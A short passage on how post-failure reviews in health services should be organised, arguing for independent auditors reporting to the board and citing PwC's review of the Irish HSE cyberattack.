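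An internal auditor working with a clinician from another service could report to the board. The auditor shouldn't report to the medical director, who accepted the risk and set many of the limits. The auditor and clinician should be free to examine decisions made long before the failure, including cuts to the nursing budget.

Reviews that look for one culprit tend to stop too early. Although the Irish attack began when an employee opened an infected spreadsheet attached to an email, PwC directed its main recommendations at the HSE's board and executives, who could change who was responsible for the risk.
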